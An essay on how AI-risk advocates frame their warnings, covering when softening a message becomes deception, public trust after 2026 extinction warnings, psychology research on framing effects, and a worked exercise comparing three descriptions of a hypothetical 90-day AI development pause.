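Everyone who explains a complicated subject leaves things out. MIRI says that it is "simply telling the truth as we know it", but it also planned a short popular book that would leave much of the nuance to an online reference. Omission becomes deception when a speaker intends her audience to believe something false, whether about AI or about her own reasons.

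A campaigner who fears both unemployment and extinction can honestly talk to a trade union about jobs. But if a member asks what worries her most and she says unemployment when it is extinction, she is lying. She would also deceive members, without saying anything false, if she let them believe the campaign exists to protect their jobs while planning to trade away job protections for a rule on training AI models, because they would want to know about that plan before supporting her.

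Ruthenis required any new description to be truthful, and calling AI systems software meets that requirement. His plan to introduce the argument in stages is harder to judge, because it would hold back examples of AI behaving like an agent until people had accepted the milder version. Teachers also begin with the simple case, so the order alone isn't dishonest. It is dishonest if the speaker is counting on people to accept the first stage only because they don't know about the second.

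People with different views will also say different things if they are candid. One commenter on Soares's essay didn't believe that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence, but thought that people with milder views could still say plainly that the risk is real and that society should do more about it. Another, writing from the perspective of someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent, could not honestly just say "stop", because a badly designed halt might make things worse. The commenter compared such a demand to that of Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

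Stating one's real reasons can also be a tactic. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI called its communications work "instrumental support" for its policy objective and described candour as a way to bring ideas into the Overton window. It also said that many organisations were already offering a softer message, which left a gap for a blunt one. These motives don't make MIRI's warnings insincere, but listeners who know that bluntness is a strategy can't take it as proof of honesty.

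### Candour and trust

Speakers who soften their message may lose credibility if the audience finds out. One commenter warned Ruthenis that AI researchers would see through a phrase such as "advanced software security" and decide that the people worried about AI were "getting sneaky". Soares thinks advocates who talk only about biological weapons will find it harder to say a year later that everyone may die. Both are predictions, but Druckman's experiments make them plausible, since his frames worked only when people trusted the source.

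Speaking plainly doesn't guarantee trust either. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that he said this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives soften their language for the press but admit their fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A writer at Talking Points Memo saw mostly left-leaning critics reflexively dismissing the warnings. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, thought the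 two men were sincere but saw no reason to believe them. These reactions are anecdotes too, and they come from people who already distrusted the industry.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, and nobody heard a softer version of the talk for comparison. The reported changes also concern people's views of the risk, not their trust in the speaker.

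Researchers could directly test how much trust a campaign loses when people discover that its leaders' main concern is not the one it advertises. They could show two groups the same message about jobs from a campaign whose leaders mainly fear extinction. One group would learn of that fear at the start and the other only afterwards, and both would then rate how much they trust the campaign.

When experts soften their warnings, people can also misjudge what those experts believe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an argument that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, and calls for attention to whether AI researchers feel able to speak honestly. If many AI researchers soften their views, those who speak plainly will seem more eccentric than they are.

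### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Some critics think that warnings of extinction help AI companies whatever the speaker intends, because a technology powerful enough to end humanity sounds worth a huge investment. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls such warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio thinks a real warning can still work as advertising.

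Many replies address the cruder charge that the warnings are a plot. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander notes that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he ran an AI company. Alexander also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. According to openparliament.ca, the researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concerns go back decades, though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. These points are good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but they don't show whether the warnings help sales.

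Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says that the September warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because they prompted politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as the companies needed to justify their valuations. It adds that whistleblowers can gain book deals and jobs from speaking out. The warnings may both attract investors and alarm voters, and investment figures alone would not show how much of the investment was due to the warnings and how much to better models.

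Seymour also objects that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, so people who warn about its goals mistake a pattern in its behaviour for a cause. Ruthenis's description would avoid this objection, because faulty software can do damage without wanting anything.

Critics also accuse companies of using the danger to shut out competitors. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won’t kill us all* reports that in 2023 Altman suggested that the US government license trusted developers, and that the head of the rival company Stability AI called licences "kinda a moat". Licences can protect large companies even if everyone who proposes them is sincere, so this objection is about the design of the rule.

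The charge of distraction returned in September 2026, when *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) named data centres and AI weapons among the subjects that people overlook. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) reports the historian Émile Torres as saying that signatories of that year's extinction statement would never sign a similar one about harm AI companies were already causing. The headline experiments are evidence against the charge that readers are distracted, but not that institutions are. A coalition like McCoy's would answer part of the charge by also campaigning on present harms.

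In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball objects that journalists assume the people who build AI know best what it will do. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says nobody can work out whether AI will kill everyone by arguing about executives' motives, and the same is true of their job titles. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, treats Coxon's post as useful testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but says some of his claims are speculative or outside his expertise.

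## When is it a mistake to be swayed by a frame, and how can one check?

A voter who supports a law after hearing it described in familiar terms may have been misled, or may have learned something. Decision theorists usually judge such cases by description invariance, the rule that a person should make the same choice under two equivalent descriptions of the options. People's choices in the disease problem break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman thought this rule so basic that they concluded in 1986 that no theory could both prescribe rational choices and describe the ones people actually make.

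McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, reply that the rule depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the listener learns nothing relevant from the wording. The second is that the listener's values determine a ranking of all the options before anyone describes them. If either assumption is false, a person can respond to the wording without being irrational.

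### What a speaker's wording gives away

*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) distinguishes logical equivalence from information equivalence. Equivalency frames are logically equivalent, but they are information equivalent only if a listener can't learn anything relevant from which one the speaker chooses. Many everyday pairs aren't information equivalent, because people don't choose their words at random.

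In one experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty one. They asked the participant to pour half the water into the empty cup, then put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. They inferred from the phrase that the cup had lost water, and speakers do tend to use it that way.

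A choice of words can also reveal an opinion. Earlier researchers had found that people gave a larger budget to a research team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie instead asked people to describe a team's record to a manager. People mentioned successes more often when they knew that the team was impressive. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team.

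Leong and colleagues (2017) tested whether people make the same inference when judging a basketball player. People valued him more when they read that he had made 40 per cent of his shots than when they read that he had missed 60 per cent. A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and their estimates were lower if they had read the "made" version. A third group saw both percentages, so the player's record was not framed for them, along with one of these estimates. They rated him higher when they were given the lower estimate. The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, but their knowledge did not reduce the effect of a frame about a medical treatment.

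A forecaster who reports a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, rather than a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one, suggests that 10 per cent is high. A listener who becomes more worried is drawing a sensible inference. The inference would be unsound if the forecaster worked for a campaign that always talks about catastrophe, because he would have used the same wording even if the chance were 1 per cent.

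Interpreting people sensibly can also lead to a belief that the evidence doesn't support. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 Americans a report on a study in which girls and boys had done equally well at maths. Half read that girls did as well as boys, which makes boys the standard, and half read the reverse. Participants then had to say which group was naturally more skilled. Among those who didn't mention these sentences as an influence, 77 per cent chose boys after the first wording and 35 per cent after the second. Participants who did better on a separate test of working out what such sentences imply were more likely to choose the group that their report had treated as the standard.

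The information in a speaker's wording explains the disease problem less well. Each version of the problem describes both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths, so it is unclear why the wording should favour the certain one. Sher and McKenzie called this an open question in their entry *Framing Effects*, and McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has yet established an explanation based on the information in the wording.

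### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the certain option is better under the first wording, and people are right to choose it more often. With the original wording, 58 per cent of his participants chose the certain option when told that 200 people would be saved, and 26 per cent when told that 400 would die. When he added the word "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 per cent. The gap fell by half, but he had only about 38 people in each group, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

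Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group before Mandel's paper appeared in its final form. They found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the word in a classroom version for years. In the two most recent years, 63 per cent of his students chose the certain option in one wording and 25 per cent in the other. Mandel disputed Simmons and Nelson's conclusions in a published reply. Marie Christin Walch and colleagues at Leibniz University Hannover also found that the effect survived "exactly" in German. A programme that saves "at most" 200 people may save fewer, so the effect should reverse with that wording if people pay attention to such limits, and it did.

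McKenzie and colleagues add that the "at least" reading is implausible for sums of money, yet gambles for money produce similar effects. That reading probably explains little of the framing effect. A better-supported explanation is that the certain option is described only in terms of the people who will live or only in terms of those who will die, while the description of the gamble includes both possibilities. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports tests of 81 variants of such problems, with samples of 906 and 521 people, and attributes part of the effect to these mismatches.

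### When someone holds both values

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects even when the person knows that the frames describe the same act. In *Frame It Again* (2020) and a 2022 article on rational framing effects, he argues that different frames can engage different values the person holds. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the king in Greek legend who must sacrifice his daughter to obey a goddess. Agamemnon knows that killing his daughter and obeying the goddess are the same act, yet he can reasonably value it differently under each description. Bermúdez thinks a rational person in such a conflict should be able to consider the choice under each frame and compare what the frames bring out.

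McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic but object that there is no settled theory of rational choice between conflicting values, and say that showing any particular framing effect comes from this kind of reflection would take much more work. Bermúdez doesn't explain the disease problem this way, and people who see only one wording can hardly be comparing two. Another worry is that if a person may act on whichever frame she has in mind, whoever speaks to her last can decide what she does.

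A frame can also tip a choice that a person's values leave open. Someone may think a hat is worth between $10 and $20 but have no exact price in mind. The citizen in the earlier example supports a halt if her weight on catastrophe is above 0.46, with delayed benefits fixed at 0.2. If, on reflection, she can only place that weight between 0.4 and 0.5, her score lies between −0.6 and +0.4, and a speech that tips her either way has not led her into error. But if she is confident that the weight is 0.6, her values support the halt, and a speech about rivalry that turns her against the halt has made her act against her values.

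### Letting the person decide

These challenges suggest a test. A shift in judgement is an error if the person would withdraw it on seeing that the descriptions are equivalent, but not if the frame brought in a fact or value that she still considers relevant. Kahneman accepted a similar idea in 2000, writing that decision-makers themselves should determine whether two versions of a problem differ enough to justify different choices.

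He and Tversky gave no figures, but they believed that most people would fail the test, because those who noticed that their answers conflicted were usually puzzled and wanted to be consistent. In a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, the share of people who showed the effect in the disease problem and later said that both versions deserved the same answer was 69 per cent in one experiment and 47 per cent in another.

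McKenzie and colleagues describe three unpublished experiments of their own. In one, people rated beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45 per cent gave different ratings. The researchers then showed them the two descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed. Fifteen per cent of participants changed their answers after this explanation, and 2 per cent did so after then reading an argument for consistency and one for using the information in the wording. In another experiment, on the disease problem, about a fifth of participants switched between the two versions, and on average they thought switching was reasonable.

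These results weaken the claim that people regard their own framing effects as errors. However, participants may have been defending answers they had just given, and in the disease experiment the researchers analysed only the 53 per cent of people who passed a difficult comprehension question. The test also doesn't show whether an answer is correct, because a person can stand by a false inference, such as one about how much fat other beef contains.

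Choices that are harmless separately can also be costly together. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices at once:

1. a certain gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000
2. a certain loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000

Seventy-three per cent of people chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better either way. Anyone who sees these totals would reject the first pair. Likewise, a government that considers one AI policy as a gain and another as a loss could adopt a combination it would have rejected if it had considered the two together.

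The test needs a small change for emphasis frames, because they highlight different considerations rather than describe the same information in different words. After a speech about safety, a person can list the other considerations she thinks are relevant and ask whether she would still reach the same judgement. If she wouldn't, the speech swayed her by making her forget something she cares about.

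### Do disputes about AI come down to forecasts?

Frames may matter less if people disagree about AI mainly because they expect different futures. Mowshowitz says that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. He acknowledges other disagreements, such as how dangerous a given capability would be and what governments can do about it. But he thinks people's expectations often lead them to see only one side of a trade-off. For example, someone who expects little progress has no reason to worry about losing control of AI.

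In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. They used three language models, two working independently and a third settling the result, to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects and the premises behind each. The models classed each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a value judgement or a definition, and filled in premises that speakers had left unstated.

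The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic. For existential risk this produced 9,182 pairs, and the models classified 82 per cent of them as real disagreements, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions. For each of these, they identified the root disagreements, which would remain if the speakers settled all the others. The table compares the share of each type of premise with the share that Koçak and colleagues would expect if people disagreed about every type equally often. It omits definitions, which made up the small remainder.

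| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of roots | Expected | Jobs: share of roots | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

On existential risk, people disagreed most about how AI would cause or prevent harm, followed by forecasts. Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where people disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but that sample was small. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts who disagreed about AI risk discussed it for months. Their views hardly converged, and that project also traced the disagreement mainly to causal beliefs and forecasts.

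This supports much of what Mowshowitz says, and it also shows that people who expect the same capabilities can still disagree about what those capabilities would cause. But Koçak and colleagues' method could hardly have identified framing as a source of disagreement. They instructed the models to exclude pairs that differed only in emphasis, and they did not treat a conflict of frames as a separate type of disagreement. In one pair, the economist Paul Krugman said that automation was no different in kind from earlier changes, while the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that talk of controlling superhuman AI distracted from problems such as job losses. The models found no premise on which the two conflicted, because Ng was arguing about which problem deserves attention, which is a typical dispute over framing.

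Another pair shows why frames and forecasts are hard to separate. The computer scientist Yann LeCun compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safer over decades. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models treated the clash of analogies as a result of a disagreement about whether AI will advance gradually. But a person might also expect gradual progress because they think of AI as a jet engine. Koçak and colleagues studied only the reasons people gave, so they can't tell whether the analogy or the forecast came first.

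The study is also limited because podcast guests are not typical of legislators or voters, and because two doctoral students checked how well the models had extracted the arguments but not how well they had classified the disagreements. It is still good evidence that changing the words would not resolve most expert disagreement about AI risk. Frames are more likely to matter when people decide which forecasts to ask for or which past technology to base them on.

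### Do the remedies work?

The best-tested remedy is to hear the other frame, which weakened the effect of equivalent wordings in Druckman's experiments. In 2004 he also reported that framing effects shrank or disappeared when people discussed the disease problem and similar ones in small groups whose members had read different wordings. The effects were more persistent in groups whose members had all read the same wording. A ministry that wants a balanced view of an AI proposal should therefore bring together people who have heard different descriptions of it, instead of briefing them all with the same paper.

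Discussion is better at removing the effects of wording than at settling forecasts. Participants in Druckman's groups could see that 200 saved out of 600 meant 400 dead, but the experts who spent months on AI risk had no similar calculation to settle their forecasts.

People can also try to consider the opposite on their own. In a 1984 study, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people mixed evidence about the death penalty. Telling them to be fair did little to reduce their bias. Telling them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result helped more. The experiment was about evidence rather than wording, but a reader can adapt the method. If a company says that its safeguard blocks 95 per cent of attacks, she can restate this as letting 5 per cent through and see whether her opinion changes. It also helps to find out how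 well other companies' safeguards work, since the basketball experts were harder to sway because they knew what was normal.

Simply noticing a frame is less reliable. In the maths experiment by Holmes and colleagues, people who named the key sentences as an influence were less affected by the wording than others, but it still shifted their answers by 22 points. In a second experiment, about groups with no stereotype attached, noticing the sentences made no such difference. Noticing seems to help only when people have a reason to distrust what the wording implies.

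The planning scholar Donald Schön and the political scientist Martin Rein proposed a more ambitious remedy in *Frame Reflection* (1994). They argued that opponents in a stubborn policy dispute can't settle it by citing facts, because each side's frame determines which facts count. Opponents should instead examine their own frames, and try to understand each other's, while working together on a practical policy. The evidence comes from case studies, including one on homelessness in Massachusetts, so it doesn't show how the same disputes would have gone without this method. The method also requires opponents to trust each other enough to admit doubts, which is rare in a public campaign.

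Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, gives similar advice for conversations in his 2019 post *Noticing Frame Differences*. When a good-faith disagreement goes on for a long time, he suggests checking whether the two people are trying to do the same thing. For example, an engineer may be explaining how a system could fail while a manager is working out who will take the blame. Arnold supports the advice with experience and examples but doesn't test whether it works. The check is easy to try, but someone who uses it to dismiss every objection as a "different frame" will miss the correct ones.

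### One plan in three versions

A reader can combine several of these remedies by writing a plan in neutral terms and then restating it in different frames. The plan below is invented but resembles Amodei's waiting period.

| Part | Neutral description |
|---|---|
| Actor | the US government, for companies in the United States |
| Trigger | a new model passes a set score on a test of AI research skills |
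| Action | the company may sell the model but not use it to develop the next one, except for safety work |
| Duration | 90 days |
| Verification | outside evaluators inspect the company's computer records |
| Ending | automatic, unless evaluators find a serious fault, in which case the company must fix it first |

The three versions must keep these terms:

- **Safety:** Before a model that can do AI research helps to build a more powerful one, independent experts get 90 days to look for dangerous faults.
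- **Rivalry:** When an American company builds a model that can do AI research, it must keep it out of most of that work for 90 days, while Chinese companies can use theirs at once.
- **Ordinary regulation:** Like a new lift, a new research model must undergo an inspection before its owner puts it to work.

The rivalry version is hostile, but a supporter could write a friendly one, arguing that by inspecting its own companies, the United States would develop the checks it needs before it can ask China to accept the same limit. Ideally, each version should come from someone who holds that view, because people tend to write weak versions of arguments they reject.

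The reader now lists her objections to each version and returns to the neutral description to see what is left of them.

| Objection | What prompted it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| "This surrenders the race." | rivalry | foreign companies may gain some ground during each wait |
| "This is science fiction." | safety | little, since no company has to wait unless a model passes the test |
| "Ninety days is too short to find a hidden fault." | safety | all of it |
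| "More red tape." | ordinary regulation | the cost of evaluators and of slower development |
| "Patients will wait longer for new medicines." | ordinary regulation | only benefits from later models, since the company can sell this one |
| "A company could use the model secretly." | the neutral description | all of it |

An objection still counts if she accepts it with the neutral terms in front of her, even if only one version brought it to mind. For example, the safety version doesn't mention the concern about foreign companies, but those companies would be just as free to continue under any description. The objection about secret use is also important, though none of the three versions prompted it.

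The same check works for the three basic objections to a pause that Mowshowitz lists: coordination is too hard, the benefits of AI are too great to give up, and AI won't become powerful enough to need a pause. The first objection narrows to whether evaluators can detect cheating and how quickly foreign rivals would catch up. The second becomes a question of what would be lost in a 90-day delay. The third is much weaker, because the wait applies only to models that pass the test, though a badly designed test could delay harmless ones.

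Suppose the reader rates her support for the plan from 0 to 10, and gives it 7 after reading the safety version, 6 after the regulation version and 3 after the rivalry version. She realises that the rivalry version led her to imagine the company losing all use of its model. The plan allows the company to sell the model, so she reverses that part of the drop. Reading the rivalry version also reminded her that she cares about her country's lead, which is a good reason to support the plan less, so she settles on 5. She might go higher if she learned that American companies were a year ahead, and lower if they were only a month ahead.
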